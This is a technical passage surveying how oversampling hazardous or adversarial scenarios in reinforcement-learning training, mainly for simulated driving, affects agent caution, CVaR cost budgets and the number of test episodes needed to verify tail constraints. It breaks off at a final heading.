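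Under the reference distribution P, 1% of trips are icy, and fast driving averages 9 points per trip while slow driving averages 6. If a sampler raises the share of icy trips to 30% in training, fast driving averages −20 there and the agent learns to drive slowly. In deployment, this loses an average of 3 points per trip.

In general, an agent can base its action on its history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. If θ stands for the scenario, the value of a policy after h is

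value(h) = Σ P(θ | h) × value(h, θ)

By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × P(h | θ)

The sampler changes only P(θ). The other terms describe what happens within a given scenario, so they don't depend on how often the sampler draws it. If h is possible in only one scenario, that scenario has probability 1 after h, however rare it was beforehand, so the best action after h stays the same, provided the sampler never excludes a scenario altogether.

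Jiang and colleagues use the term "aleatoric parameters" for conditions that the history leaves uncertain. These conditions may be truly random or impractical to check, as when a car would have to stop and test the road.

Oversampling can do harm only when the agent is uncertain about the scenario, and even then it doesn't always. Raising the share of ice from 1% to 30% multiplies the odds of ice by about 42, both at the start and after every history. The trained agent is therefore too cautious when the true probability of ice, given what it has observed, is between about 0.1% and 4%. Below that range, the inflated probability stays under 4%, the threshold above which slowing down is right. Above that range, the agent should slow down anyway.

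### Hazards the agent can recognise

If the vehicle can see ice, the best policy is to drive fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones. This policy scores 9.96 under P and is still the best when 30% of trips are icy, so the extra icy episodes only give the agent more practice on ice.

The agent doesn't have to see the hazard directly. A robot can work out that its load is heavy from how its arm moves, but only if its policy uses past observations. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) shows that when hidden conditions call for incompatible actions, a policy that uses only the current state has to compromise between them. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) evaluates one remedy, a network that is trained on the true physical conditions in simulation and then estimates them during the episode. If hard scenarios are oversampled in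 that training, though, the network's estimates will lean towards the conditions in those scenarios whenever the evidence is weak.

Careless data handling can also remove a condition that the agent had recognised from the training data. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends storing the inferred conditions with every recorded example, because an action that was right for a heavy load misleads training when the record omits the load.

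A curriculum can even make a visible cue useless. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows this with a puzzle in which an agent pushes a box to a goal. A hidden factor sets both the colour of the box and the reward. Pushing the box in earns 10 when it is yellow and loses 10 when it is blue, and it is blue three quarters of the time. If a curriculum paints every box yellow without changing the hidden factor, pushing a yellow box earns −5 on average, and the agent learns never to push.

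Their test for whether a curriculum can safely change a variable uses a diagram of which variables influence which. A change is safe if, given the agent's observations and action, knowing about the change would tell us nothing more about later rewards. Moving the box's starting position passes this test, but repainting the box fails. The test requires knowing the causal structure, but not how often different values occur.

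The Bayes argument concerns the best possible policy, which real training may not find. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training across very different dynamics can make a robot conservative even in normal conditions. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) cautions that the critic also has to track values that keep shifting as the curriculum changes.

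Still, some results with mostly visible hazards are encouraging. In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), driving agents trained on 1,000 generated near-collision scenarios maintained their performance in 200 ordinary traffic scenarios. This result fits the argument because other cars are usually visible, but the experiment did not compare visible hazards with hidden ones.

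### Correcting the agent's belief

Jiang and colleagues start from a robust version of prioritized level replay (PLR), an existing curriculum method that trains on the scenarios with the highest estimated regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a scenario and the agent's own. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates a guarantee for methods of this kind. Under certain conditions on the rewards, if the agent and the curriculum reach an equilibrium, the agent can solve every solvable scenario. But its choices may still be suboptimal under P when it can't tell scenarios apart.

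The simplest correction, naive grounding, draws the hidden condition from P and lets the curriculum choose everything else. The curriculum might choose the shape of the road, but not whether it is icy. The agent's beliefs are then correct, but it gets very little practice on ice.

Their own method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the curriculum choose the ice too and corrects the data afterwards. In their driving task, each tile of a track is icy with a probability q that varies from track to track. Under P, q follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 15, so about 6% of tiles are icy on average. One pass goes like this:

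1. The curriculum picks any track it likes, say one with 40% ice.
2. The agent drives, and 4 of the first 10 tiles turn out to be icy.
3. Bayes' rule, starting from the true frequencies, gives the belief about q that this history justifies. It is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 21, which has a mean of 19%.
4. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state, redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles from that belief, and carries out the agent's action.
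5. The policy update uses the reward and next state from the second simulator, in place of those from the original track.

The agent therefore trains as if 19% of the tiles ahead were icy. This is above the usual 6% because the agent has just encountered a lot of ice, but well below the curriculum's 40%.

The histories still come up in the wrong proportions, but this does no harm if the policy can choose its action separately for each history. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal on the corrected data is also optimal under P, after every history that training covers. With a curriculum that maximises regret, this guarantee extends to the histories of rare scenarios, where a policy trained directly on P might do badly with little effect on its average performance.

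### Hidden fruit and black ice

They tested the correction in two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent has to get through up to eight rooms by kicking down locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and nothing indicates which. The apple is correct 70% of the time. A correct apple earns a reward of 3, and a correct banana earns 10. Always eating the banana is therefore best, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1 for always eating the apple.

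After 200 million training steps, an agent trained on scenarios drawn directly from P averaged only about 1.0 because it struggled to get through the rooms. Uncorrected PLR did worst. Its curriculum kept switching the correct fruit to whichever the agent was not choosing, so the agent never settled on one. Naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR here because the hidden condition affects only the final reward, solved more complex layouts and learned to choose the banana consistently. Uncorrected PLR did less harm when the probability of the apple was further from 77%, the point at which the two fruits are equally good. This is consistent with a shift mattering only when it pushes a belief across a decision threshold.

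The second task is the icy road. The car can't brake or accelerate on icy tiles, and the ice is invisible. The agents trained on random tracks for 5 million steps and then drove on longer Formula 1 tracks. These are the average returns over ten training runs:

| Ice on the test tracks | Drawn from P | Uncorrected PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As under P, about 6% | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
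| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR clearly outperformed the others at 40% and 60% ice, and it lost almost no performance on the normal mix. This is good evidence that an agent can train on a lot of hidden ice without becoming too cautious.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the correction was needed to prevent over-caution. Uncorrected PLR gave its agent too little ice, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and so more regret. Its poor results show that a distorted mix does harm, but showing that too much ice produces an overcautious agent would have required a method that oversampled ice without correcting for it. The proof doesn't strictly cover this task either, because the driving agent's network had no memory and so couldn't treat every history separately.

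### What the correction requires

SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any exact state, the true frequencies of the hidden condition, and a way to compute the belief. Computing the belief was easy on the icy tracks, where counting icy and dry tiles is enough, but would be much harder for something like the intentions of other drivers. Running the second simulator raised the training time from about 24 hours to 42.

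The frequencies are probably the hardest part. If 5% of trips are icy and the designer thinks only 1% are, the corrected agent in the earlier example will drive fast when it should drive slowly. *DRED* (2024) notes that these frequencies are rarely known in practice, and generates training scenarios that resemble a limited sample of real ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, similarly align a curriculum for robot navigation with real-world tasks. Their method's success rate was 6.8% higher than that of a leading curriculum method and 6.5% higher than that of a curriculum designed by experts. Both approaches limit the distortion of the training mix, whereas SAMPLR leaves the mix distorted and corrects what the agent learns.

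### Weighting episodes or correcting beliefs

Importance weights also remove the accidental caution. In the fast-or-slow example, an icy episode gets a weight of 1/30 and a dry one a weight of 1.41, which brings the weighted score of fast driving back to 9. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) uses importance weights and learns the sampler together with the policy. Weighting doesn't require a second simulator, and it works for policies without memory.

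The drawback of weighting is that it applies to the whole episode, including the parts the agent can see. If 300 of 1,000 training episodes are icy but ice's real share is 1%, the weights make those 300 count as 10. The agent gets a less noisy signal about ice, but ice influences the policy no more than its 1% share. SAMPLR corrects only the hidden part, so every icy situation the agent reaches counts in full. This helps when the agent should handle rare situations well, not just do well on average, but checking a CVaR budget still requires weights or fresh episodes.

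*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) leaves the training data biased and checks the resulting policy instead. Before each update, the method picks the sampler it predicts will most improve the next policy's average return under P. It then measures that return by running the new policy across the hidden conditions and weighting each result by the true probability of its condition. A sampler that made the agent too timid would score badly, so the method would learn to avoid it. The check is practical only when there are few hidden variables.

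### Intended and accidental pessimism

SAMPLR optimizes average performance under P, which isn't always what a designer wants. In the fast-or-slow example, if the corrected agent can't tell when there is ice, it drives fast and incurs a cost of 100 on one trip in a hundred.

A CVaR constraint is meant to make the agent more cautious, and does so by treating the worst scenarios as up to 1/α times as likely as under P. Always driving fast has a CVaR of 2 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.1. With a budget of 5, the constraint at α = 0.5 allows this policy, while the constraint at α = 0.1 forces the agent to drive slowly on at least half of its trips. Driving slowly loses reward, but the designer has accepted this loss to protect against ice becoming ten times as likely.

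Oversampling hard scenarios without correcting for it makes the agent more cautious than the designer intended. Suppose ice occurs in 1% of real episodes but 30% of sampled ones, and the icy episodes all fall in the worst half. Ice then makes up 60% of that half, so a designer who sets α = 0.5 to protect against a doubling of ice gets protection against a sixtyfold increase.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) precisely describes the intended kind of caution for an agent that is unsure how its surroundings behave. In earlier work by Chow and colleagues, an adversary changes the probabilities of chance events within an episode. Here it can also change the starting probabilities of the hidden conditions, but the two changes together can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. For a taxi at α = 0.1, where the limit is 10, the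 adversary could make heavy traffic five times as likely and an unlucky run of red lights twice as likely. If the taxi then sees that the roads are clear, the pessimism about traffic no longer affects its choices.

In one experiment, Greenberg and colleagues gave an agent a choice between a short path across an exposed bridge, which rain makes slippery, and a longer, safer path. The agent wasn't told the weather but could try to infer it. An agent trained to maximize mean return took the bridge and occasionally fell, while one trained on the worst 1% of weather took the longer path. With RoML, the latter's average return remained competitive.

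RoML's caution comes from its unweighted sampling, so correcting its episodes fully to P would remove the pessimism the designer wanted. In principle, SAMPLR's belief could start from the frequencies in the worst fraction α instead of those in P, but these would have to be re-estimated as the policy changes.

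## What share of training scenarios should be adversarial?

Samplers such as RoML set the frequency of hard scenarios automatically. Many driving researchers use a simpler method and choose the proportions of nominal and adversarial scenarios themselves. Nominal scenarios come from ordinary conditions, while adversarial scenarios are ones that a person or program picked or generated to make the agent fail. The mixing ratio ρ is the share of training episodes that use adversarial scenarios.

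The easiest way to enforce a cost budget is to cap the agent's mean cost over the whole mixture. The choice of ρ then affects both what the agent learns and what the budget guarantees in deployment.

### What a budget on the mixture guarantees

Let n be the agent's mean cost in nominal scenarios and a its mean cost in adversarial ones. A budget of d on the mixture requires

(1 − ρ) × n + ρ × a ≤ d

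Costs are never negative, so neither term can exceed d. The nominal cost n is therefore at most d/(1 − ρ), and the adversarial cost a is at most d/ρ. With ρ = 0.2 and d = 5, the agent could average a cost of up to 6.25 in nominal scenarios or 25 in adversarial ones, but not both.

Now suppose that a share q of deployment episodes is adversarial. The mean cost in deployment is (1 − q) × n + q × a, which has the same form as the earlier bound for partial shifts. It equals

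[(1 − q)/(1 − ρ)] × (1 − ρ)n + [q/ρ] × ρa

The quantities (1 − ρ)n and ρa add up to at most d, so

mean cost in deployment ≤ d × the larger of (1 − q)/(1 − ρ) and q/ρ

These two fractions are the density ratios of nominal and adversarial scenarios relative to the training mixture. The results below show the factor by which the deployment cost could exceed the budget.

| Adversarial share in deployment, q | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
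| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.225 | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2 | 1.2 |

The factor is 1.225 at ρ = 0.2 and q = 0.02, even though deployment is much easier than training, because the bound has to allow for an agent that incurs all its cost in nominal scenarios, perhaps because training against attacks made it worse at normal driving. If adversarial scenarios cost at least as much as nominal ones, which is easy to check, a lower adversarial share can't raise the mean cost. The deployment cost then stays within d whenever q ≤ ρ, and the designer only has to set ρ at or above the highest plausible q.

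Without that assumption, a compromise value of ρ works best. If q could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, the two fractions are equal at ρ = 0.4/(1 − 0.02 + 0.4), or about 0.29. The deployment cost is at most 1.38 times the budget across that range, compared with 2 times at ρ = 0.2. Tightening the training budget from 5 to 3.6 would keep the deployment cost within 5.

If the nominal scenarios come from P, their share 1 − ρ also limits the importance weights, as the share ν does. At ρ = 0.2, no weight can exceed 1.25.

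### How this differs from a CVaR cap

In the vehicle example, the designer could label the hard and extreme scenarios as adversarial and keep them in their usual proportion of nine to one. With ρ = 0.2, the three policies have these mean costs:

| Policy | Nominal scenarios | Adversarial scenarios | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.2 | 6.7 | 1.50 |
| Measured | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.68 |

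All three policies satisfy a mixture budget of 5, including the fast policy, which violates a CVaR constraint at α = 0.1. The adversarial scenarios here are exactly the worst tenth of P, so their mean cost equals the CVaR, but the mixture averages them with four times as many low-cost episodes. The fast policy would exceed the budget only if the adversarial share ρ were above 74%.

The designer can get the stricter result by multiplying the budget by ρ. A mixture budget of 0.2 × 5 = 1 guarantees an adversarial mean of at most 5. The fast policy then fails and the measured one passes, as they do under the CVaR constraint. This works better than a tightened mean budget under P, which rejected all three policies, because nominal costs use up less of the budget under the mixture.

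However, it works only because the labels match the tail. A CVaR cap identifies the tail from the costs and needs no labels, which matters when the agent fails in a scenario where nobody expected it to. Suppose one scenario makes up 1% of the nominal episodes, and therefore 0.8% of the mixture. A mean budget of 5 on the mixture lets that scenario cost as much as 625, while a CVaR cap of 5 at α = 0.1 limits it to 62.5.

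The mixture bound also assumes that the adversarial scenarios in deployment resemble those in training. If every adversarial encounter were extreme, the measured policy's adversarial cost would be 15 instead of 3.3. When a program generates the scenarios, q is hard even to interpret, because generated attacks are not a sample of real hazards.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't need q. It gives a lower bound on the agent's return in real traffic: the return against the simulated attacker, minus a penalty that grows with the difference between the attacker and ordinary traffic. The penalty is

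highest possible value × γ√2/(1 − γ) × √(Kullback–Leibler divergence)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. With a typical γ of 0.99, the middle factor is 140. A divergence of only 0.01 then gives a penalty of 14 times the highest value the agent could achieve, so the bound tells a designer almost nothing.

Applying a CVaR cap to the mixture itself is more useful. When α = ρ ≤ 1/2, the cap limits the mean cost to d in nominal and adversarial scenarios separately, so the limit holds for every q. At ρ = α = 0.2, the fast policy fails with a CVaR of 6.7 and the measured policy passes with 3.3.

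### Testing different ratios

These bounds give the minimum ρ needed for the guarantee, not the ρ that produces the best agent. There is good reason to use some adversarial scenarios. For example, in *LLM-attacker*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) had language models write the code that selects which vehicles attack, and the resulting agent had half the collision rate of one trained on normal scenarios. Direct comparisons of different shares are harder to find.

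*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison in the driving simulator CARLA. Its program selects the vehicle closest to the agent and assigns it a dangerous manoeuvre that suits its position, such as sudden braking if it is in front. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, edits the vehicle's expected path to include the manoeuvre. The program then smooths the path so that a real car could follow it.

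Chen and colleagues trained agents with one challenging scenario for every 2, 4, 8 or 16 normal ones. They reported the mean and standard deviation of the results across three training runs.

| Ratio | ρ | Crash rate, challenging | Collisions per km, challenging | Crash rate, normal | Collisions per km, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:2 | 33% | 50% ± 10% | 18.13 ± 7.36 | 27% ± 15% | 2.47 ± 2.47 |
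| 1:4 | 20% | 27% ± 6% | 11.21 ± 14.89 | 20% ± 10% | 1.30 ± 0.85 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 30% ± 10% | 5.33 ± 2.27 | 23% ± 15% | 2.30 ± 1.62 |
| 1:16 | 6% | 30% ± 10% | 5.56 ± 3.12 | 17% ± 6% | 1.60 ± 0.88 |

Chen and colleagues prefer 1:8 and conclude that both higher and lower shares hurt performance. The evidence for this is weak. The 1:8 agents had the fewest collisions per kilometre on the challenging test, but their lead over the 1:16 agents was a tenth of the standard deviation. The 1:8 agents didn't have the lowest crash rate on either test, and in normal traffic the 1:4 and 1:16 agents did better on both measures. The crash rates and their spreads match what ten test episodes per run would produce. If there were ten, the gap between 27% and 30% is one crash in thirty episodes.

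The 1:2 agents crashed most often on the challenging test, although they had practised on the largest number of challenging scenarios. That would be 15 crashes in 30 episodes, against 8 or 9 for each of the other ratios. They may have had too few normal episodes to learn to drive well, but three runs per ratio aren't enough to tell.

The comparison also lacks agents with ρ = 0. The nearest substitute comes from a second environment, which Chen and colleagues built from recorded traffic. Agents trained there at a ratio of 1:4 did slightly better than agents trained with the same learning algorithm but without attacks. They crashed in 5% of normal scenarios rather than 6%, and in 34% of challenging scenarios rather than 38%.

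### Raising the share during training

An agent that can barely steer will fail in nearly every adversarial scenario, so some researchers begin with few attacks and add more as the agent improves. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* with a generator called SAGE. They fine-tuned two copies of a model that predicts vehicle paths, one mainly to cause collisions and the other mainly to produce realistic driving. Averaging the parameters of the two copies in different proportions produces attackers of any intermediate aggressiveness.

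The probability of an adversarial episode rises from 10% to 90% over the first half of training, then stays at 90%. The weight on aggressiveness also rises, from 0.5 to 1. If the probability rises linearly, about 70% of all training episodes are adversarial, several times the share that Chen and colleagues recommend.

Nie and colleagues trained agents on 300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested them on 70 others. They compared SAGE with a simple rule-based attacker and with CAT, an earlier method that selects the predicted path most likely to cause a collision with the agent.

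| Attacker in training | Collisions, normal | Collisions, adversarial | Route completed, normal | Average speed, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23% | 44% | 72% | 9.0 |
| Rule-based | 13% | 33% | 63% | 6.0 |
| CAT | 18% | 37% | 67% | 7.2 |
| SAGE | 16% | 31% | 77% | 9.3 |

The SAGE agent had fewer collisions in normal traffic than the agent trained without attacks, and it drove slightly faster. A high adversarial share therefore doesn't have to make ordinary driving worse. The agent trained against the rule-based attacker had even fewer collisions, but it drove a third slower than the agent trained without attacks and completed less of its route.

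SAGE's safety gain in normal traffic is smaller when measured by total safety cost, which counts leaving the road as well as collisions. That cost was 0.48 for SAGE and 0.50 for training without attacks, a difference well within the spread between runs. Nie and colleagues also didn't test SAGE with a constant adversarial share, so the improvement may come from its more realistic attackers and not from the schedule.

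*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie et al., 2026) uses a similar schedule. The probability of generating a new attack rises from 0 to 90% by the middle of training. The remaining episodes come from a library that holds up to five earlier attacks for each normal scenario, so many of them are adversarial too. Once the library is full, at least 98% of episodes would be adversarial if the program drew from it at random. Mei and colleagues also report better driving in normal traffic, so the adversarial shares that have worked range from about a tenth of training to nearly all of it.

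None of these agents had a cost budget. If a budget applies to the mixture, changing ρ on a schedule also changes the measured cost, even when the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent averages a cost of 1 in nominal scenarios and 9 in adversarial ones. Its mixture cost is 1.8 when ρ is 0.1 and 8.2 when ρ is 0.9. If ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, the agent meets a budget of 5 early on and exceeds it later, and a Lagrangian method would respond by making it more cautious.

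The labels let the training program fix this by averaging nominal and adversarial costs separately, then combining the two averages in fixed proportions, whatever the current ρ. With an assumed adversarial share of 20%, this agent's cost stays at 2.6 as ρ changes. The nominal average becomes noisier as nominal episodes become rarer, which is a reason not to let ρ get too close to 1.

### Scenarios that nobody can survive

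A program that searches for collisions will sometimes find one that no driver could avoid, such as a car in the next lane swerving straight into the agent. Mei and colleagues call a scenario solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. The agent can't learn to avoid the crash in an unsolvable scenario, because it learns from some actions turning out better than others, and every action there leads to the same collision.

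Unsolvable scenarios also use up the budget of a tail constraint. Suppose an unavoidable collision has a cost of 50 and occurs in 1% of training episodes. At α = 0.1, these collisions contribute at least 0.01 × 50/0.1 = 5 to the CVaR of every policy. A budget of 5 then leaves no room for any other cost. If the collisions were slightly more common, no policy could satisfy the constraint, so λ would keep rising and make the agent more cautious in scenarios where it could still reduce its cost.

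Before Mei and colleagues corrected their generator, about 4% of its attacks were unsolvable according to their test. At ρ = 0.2, those attacks would contribute about 4 to the CVaR in this example, or four fifths of the budget. Above a ρ of about 0.25, the constraint would be impossible to satisfy. A designer who saw the agent become timid might blame the adversarial share, although the cause would be a small number of unsolvable scenarios.

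Supervised learning offers a precedent. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models on about 5,000 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. Models that minimised the CVaR of the loss had lower and less stable accuracy than models that minimised the average loss, both overall and for the worst-served demographic group. The CVaR models' training loss fell steadily, so the optimisation was working.

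Zhai and colleagues suspected that the problems with CVaR training came from outliers, records that a model can't fit well, for example because their labels are wrong. They trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,000 or so records, CVaR training became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the labels at random, which barely affected ordinary training but brought the problems with CVaR back.

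A tail average uses only the records with the highest loss, where outliers are much more common than in the data as a whole. To limit the effect of outliers, Zhai and colleagues sort each batch by loss, ignore a small fraction at the top, and compute the tail average from the rest. The ignored fraction should be at least the share of outliers, which the designer has to guess.

This remedy is risky for safety costs, because cost alone doesn't show whether the highest-cost scenario is hopeless or a real hazard that a better policy could handle. In the vehicle example, ignoring the worst 1% of outcomes removes the extreme scenario and lowers the fast policy's CVaR at α = 0.1 from 6.7 to 2.7. The policy then satisfies the constraint despite its cost of 40 in that scenario.

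In a simulator, the designer can check directly whether an attack is solvable. Mei and colleagues generated 32 possible attacks for each recorded scenario and ran a rule-based expert driver in each one. They counted an attack as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of the route. Then they fine-tuned the generator to prefer solvable attacks. The number of unsolvable attacks fell from 606 to 20 out of roughly 15,000. The attacks remained about as dangerous, as measured by the average time to collision at the closest moment, which stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

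The test can err in both directions. The expert is given the exact future path of every other vehicle, so it may survive attacks that a driver with ordinary sensors could not. But it responds to threats only by braking or accelerating, so it may fail where swerving would have worked.

Unsolvable scenarios can still occur on the road after they are removed from training. If some collisions in deployment are unavoidable, any estimate of the deployed agent's total cost should include their cost, even though it shouldn't influence training.

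### Choosing among the solvable scenarios

Mei and colleagues also select scenarios by how likely the current agent is to fail in them. Every 25,000 training steps, they record the actions the agent would take in 149 fixed situations. A separate network uses this record and data from earlier attempts at each scenario to predict the agent's chance of success in that scenario. They then draw scenarios with probability proportional to the predicted chance of failure.

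Sampling scenarios in proportion to the agent's chance of failure makes the solvability check more important. If 4% of a library is unsolvable and the agent succeeds in 70% of the other scenarios, this sampling would raise the unsolvable share of training episodes from 4% to 12%.

Mei and colleagues tested the agents on 98 recorded scenarios and on adversarial versions. The unrestricted attacks in the second row come from CAT.

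| Training scenarios | Crash rate, normal | Crash rate, adversarial | Route completed, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% |
| Unrestricted attacks, random choice | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% |
| Solvable attacks, random choice | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% |

Compared with training on recorded traffic alone, the full method reduced crashes by 37% in normal traffic and by 22% under attack. It also needed 41% fewer training steps than training with unrestricted attacks to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%.

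The effect of each individual step is less certain. Restricting training to solvable attacks lowered the normal crash rate by 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. Choosing scenarios by predicted failure lowered it by another 3 points. Two simpler methods, using fixed difficulty scores or the agent's past results, did no better than random choice on most measures. The gain therefore seems to depend on knowing which scenarios are currently difficult for the agent.

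Too much focus on difficulty can also hurt training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* generates several possible attacks for each scenario, estimates the agent's return under each one, and picks an attack with probability proportional to exp(−return/τ). When τ is close to 0, it always picks the worst attack, and when τ is large, the choice is nearly random. An intermediate value of 0.1 produced the best agents. Always picking the worst attack produced weaker agents, probably because it overwhelmed them early in training.

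With the full method, the crash rate in normal traffic was 15.9%, compared with 20.9% for agents trained on recorded traffic alone. On four sets of adversarial scenarios, it was between 22% and 29%, compared with 31% to 37%. The result in normal traffic suggests that training on attacks can improve ordinary driving too. It is much stronger evidence than three runs of a single algorithm, because the rates are averages over six learning algorithms with five runs each.

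## How many episodes does it take to verify a tail constraint?

Benchmark studies sometimes test a trained policy on 100 episodes. At α = 0.1, the CVaR estimate is then the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes, and the other 90 affect it only by ranking below the cutoff. Ten episodes are too few if much of the tail cost comes from a rare scenario.

The fast policy in the vehicle example has a CVaR of 6.7, so it should fail a budget of 5. But its extreme scenario occurs in only 1% of episodes, so there is a 37% chance that 100 episodes don't include it. In that case, the worst ten episodes cost at most 3 each, and the policy passes. If the extreme scenario occurs once, the policy usually fails, with an estimate between 5.5 and 6.7. If it occurs twice, the estimate rises to about 10.

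To control this risk, a designer can compute an upper confidence bound from the test results. The bound exceeds the true CVaR in at least a fraction 1 − δ of tests, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

### A bound for any cost distribution

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a bound that needs only independent test episodes and a known maximum cost M. It relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of episodes that cost more than x is at most ε above the observed share, for every x at once, where

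ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The worst distribution that fits the data under this inequality takes a share ε of the cheapest episodes and raises their cost to M. The worst fraction α then consists of ε at cost M and the worst α − ε of the observed episodes:

bound = [ ε × M + (α − ε) × (average of the worst α − ε observed) ] / α

If ε ≥ α, the invented episodes fill the whole tail and the bound is M. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows that this form of the bound is equivalent to Thomas and Learned-Miller's more complicated formula.

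With 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, ε is √(2.996/200) = 0.122. This exceeds α = 0.1, so the bound equals M even if all 100 episodes have zero cost. The test results can affect the bound only when n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2α²), which is about 150 episodes at α = 0.1 and 15,000 at α = 0.01.

The maximum cost matters just as much. The results below are for the measured policy, whose CVaR is 3.3, assuming that each scenario's frequency in the test equals its probability under P.

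| Maximum cost, M | Bound after 10,000 episodes | Episodes needed for a bound of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 4.9 | 8,800 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 52 million |

The policy and the data are the same in every row. What changes is how much an unseen episode could cost.

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*. They had language models write programs that allocate computing resources, then checked whether each program beat an existing one, by average difference in cost, even on the worst 5% of workloads. Most checks used about 28,000 workloads at 99% confidence. This makes ε about 0.009, so the bound still sets almost a fifth of the tail to M. Of the 35 programs, 24 passed.

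In one task, placing servers, three of the five programs compared their own solution with the existing program's and kept the better one, so their M was zero. The other two had no such safeguard, and their M was 134,000. All five beat the existing program in the observed tail, but only the three with the safeguard passed. Limiting the worst outcome can therefore tighten the bound more than extra testing does. A speed limiter might have the same effect in a vehicle.

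If the cost has no known maximum, no number of episodes is enough without further assumptions, because a scenario too rare to appear in the test could have an arbitrarily high cost. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that the probability of very high costs falls quickly as the cost increases. Test data can't confirm this for costs that nobody has observed.

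### 240,000 episodes or 1,200

Suppose the maximum cost is 1,000, the budget is 25, α is 0.1, and the agent incurs no cost at all during the test. The observed part of the bound is zero, which leaves ε × 1,000/0.1. To bring this down to 25, ε has to be 0.0025, so

n = 2.996 / (2 × 0.0025²) ≈ 240,000

Counting failures requires far fewer episodes. Call any episode with a nonzero cost a failure, and let p be its probability. The chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, so seeing none rules out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Even if every failure costs 1,000, the CVaR is at most 1,000 × p/0.1, which is within the budget when p is at most 0.0025. Solving 0.9975ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 1,200 episodes without a failure.

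Both calculations use the same data, confidence level and maximum cost. The general bound needs 200 times as many episodes because the DKW inequality has to hold at every cost level at once with the same ε, which must be large enough for the middle of the distribution, where sampling noise is greatest. With n episodes, an estimated share near 50% has a typical error of 0.5/√n, compared with 0.05/√n for a share near 0.25%. To halve the failure rate it can rule out, the general bound needs four times as many episodes, while the binomial bound needs twice as many.

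An older bound by Brown (2007) adds M × √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)) to the estimated CVaR. It does a little worse here, needing about 330,000 episodes, but it scales better as α shrinks. At α = 0.01 it needs 3.3 million episodes, against 24 million for the bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller. They acknowledge that their bound can be looser than Brown's, though it was significantly tighter in most of their experiments. Brown's proof also requires a continuous cost distribution, so it doesn't cover a cost that counts collisions.

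Other bounds close most of the gap by adapting to the data. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound whose error term shrinks when the CVaR is small. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a bound for the mean that uses the observed variance. Dividing that bound by α gives a bound on the CVaR, and about 3,400 episodes would then be enough in this example.

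The binomial method has two limitations. It treats every failure as if it cost the maximum, and it is useless if nearly every episode has some small cost. The threshold formula for CVaR helps with the second. If p is the probability of a cost above some level c, then

CVaR ≤ c + p × (M − c)/α

If no episode has a cost above 5, verifying a budget of 25 takes about 1,500 episodes. The designer has to choose both c and n before seeing the results. A test that allows one failure needs about 1,900 episodes, and one that allows three needs about 3,100. Running 1,200 episodes, seeing a failure and then adding 700 more gives the policy two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

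### Scenarios and repeats

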